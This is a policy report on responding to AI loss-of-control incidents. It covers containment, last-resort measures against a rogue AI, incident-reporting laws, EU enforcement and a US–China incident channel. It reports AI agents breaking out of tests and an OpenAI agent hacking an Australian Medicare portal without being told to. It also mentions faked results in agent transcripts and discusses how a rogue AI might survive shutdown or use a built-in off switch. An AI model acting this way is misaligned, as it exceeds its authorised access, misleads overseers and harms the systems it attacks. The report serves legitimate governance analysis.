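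The report found no clear threshold for escalating an incident to an emergency response. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for its own staff, but that limit does not cover when a government should step in.

Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential for containment but may not be enough, and any measure may fail if the AI has gained substantial resources before people detect it. Containment therefore depends on early detection. A company that can cut off an agent in five minutes gains little if it takes two weeks to notice the agent.

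A recovery plan should set out who checks that no copies, stolen credentials or hidden programs remain, and who then decides when normal work can resume. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without properly making those checks, and agents got out again within hours. In Gruetzemacher's framework, resilience is a separate task from the immediate response, and involves preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance to withstand an incident.

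Governments have begun to rehearse parts of such a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded. Hugging Face faced this problem on a small scale in July, when it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. If such agents attacked a power grid, a government might blame a rival state.

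IST ran two exercises of its own and found a large gap in participants' understanding of what loss of control could involve. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, concluded that the US government's AI plan left gaps in its readiness for incidents. In China, a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

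### Last-resort options

Switching off one company's servers would not stop a rogue AI that had spread across the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States might then do alone and at short notice. He considers only an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the government. He thinks that if officials knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power to those data centres instead.

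**Electromagnetic pulse.** One plan would be to explode nuclear warheads in space to destroy the hardware that the AI runs on, or at least its power supply. The explosions would send out pulses that induce high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse could induce about 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components.

However, buildings would weaken the effect. Windowless metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

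The attack would do enormous harm to people by cutting off electricity and communications over wide areas. It might also cripple the human response more than the AI, which could survive on shielded machines or restore itself from backups. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option would be viable.

**Shutting down the internet.** This would aim to stop an AI from spreading further and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

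- Large network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The organisations at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses could stop answering. Nine of these 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States, so this might be the easiest to arrange. But stored copies of the addresses would keep many sites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
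- Workers could disconnect the physical links. There are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some.

An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of essential infrastructure, and it would harm more people the longer it lasted. It also would not remove the AI from any machine, so people would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet, much like the sites that disconnected themselves because of the Morris worm.

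**Programs that fight the AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue copies and delete them, ideally faster than they could replace themselves.

These programs would probably do less direct damage than the other options, though they would still enter and burden computers without their owners' consent. They could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But they would be difficult to control, because a program restricted enough to be safe may be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and a less restricted one could itself go rogue. A built-in off switch would help people end the operation, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

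Vermeer considers these programs more promising than the other options, but concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He suggests that a government might combine them, and that agreements made with other countries before a crisis would allow less destructive choices.

Deciding whether to use a measure would be hard even if it worked. Suppose that a rogue AI has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people and that an internet shutdown would reduce this chance by a fifth. The shutdown would save 2 million lives on average (10% × 1/5 × 100 million), so it would be justified only if it caused fewer deaths than that. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the limit would be 200,000 deaths. These numbers are invented, and officials in a real crisis might have no better estimates.

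### What developers must report

Laws on AI incidents apply at a much earlier stage, when a developer learns that something has gone wrong and has to tell an authority. Stix and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both explicitly cover loss of control. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

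| Rule | Who must report | What counts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that have signed it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
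| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours |

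The European reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. California's go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to a new office in its financial regulator. In each case the time limit runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that never searches its records can leave an incident unreported without missing a deadline.

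California's threshold for AI incidents is high. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The faked results in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents might meet the first two conditions, but whether they meet the third is debatable.

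The laws also impose security duties. The EU's AI Act requires adequate protection for the models and the machines that run them. Under the code, this protection must cover outside attackers other than states, and insiders, including models that might copy out their own weights, which is close to RAND's level SL3. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their plans for protecting unreleased weights and managing the risks of using models internally, but it sets no particular security level.

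### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The case is a useful test of the reporting laws because it involved a long delay but little harm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament in November.

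The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read some of the server's internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept its access. Unlike the agents in the July break-ins, it had not been told to hack anything, so switching to safer hacking tests would not have prevented this incident.

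OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. They emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. They used an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

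Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in a speech at the United Nations. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with the late disclosure.

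If the reporting periods had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, by 17 August under the EU code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's ordinary limit. The email of 10 September would have come after all three deadlines.

But probably none of these limits applied. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 probably required no report. New York's law was not yet in force and will have much the same threshold. The EU code comes closest to requiring one, but OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, happened outside Europe, or took place during research.

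Even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent has broken into, which most needs to know because it has to close the security hole and check for damage. A duty to notify victims within a few days, whatever the size of the harm, would have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline for reporting catastrophes. The warnings would also have to go to someone who reliably reads them, since an urgent one can sit unread in a public inbox. The Australian government has set up a taskforce, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

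### Whether European law covers tests

The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' break-ins. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents this as the first test of that power. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

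Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the break-ins affected organisations in the EU. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in sales.

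Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and all of them happened in tests or internal work. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that legal experts questioned the reach of the EU's powers before the AI Office sent its requests.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that exception may not help the Commission. That exception is meant for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI thought their tests were sealed. A developer that tests carelessly could therefore be in a better legal position than one that openly plans a real-world trial.

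The Commission has a stronger argument if the duty to assess and reduce risks applies throughout a model's life. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest for models that the public can use. Of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, but the research model never was. If the law does not cover models that are never released, it leaves out the period when operators know least about a system and have often switched off its misuse filters.

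### A channel between Washington and Beijing

No domestic reporting law can solve the problem of an AI that attacks computers in another country. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. After meeting President Xi again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

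The channel's value will depend on what each side can report and how soon. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own test. Each side also has reason to keep quiet, because an honest report could reveal how capable its models are or which of its systems are vulnerable.

Even so, a quick message could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. An early admission with technical evidence would give Beijing a reason to wait before responding. But Beijing might not believe the message, because a state that had launched the attack deliberately could also blame a runaway AI.
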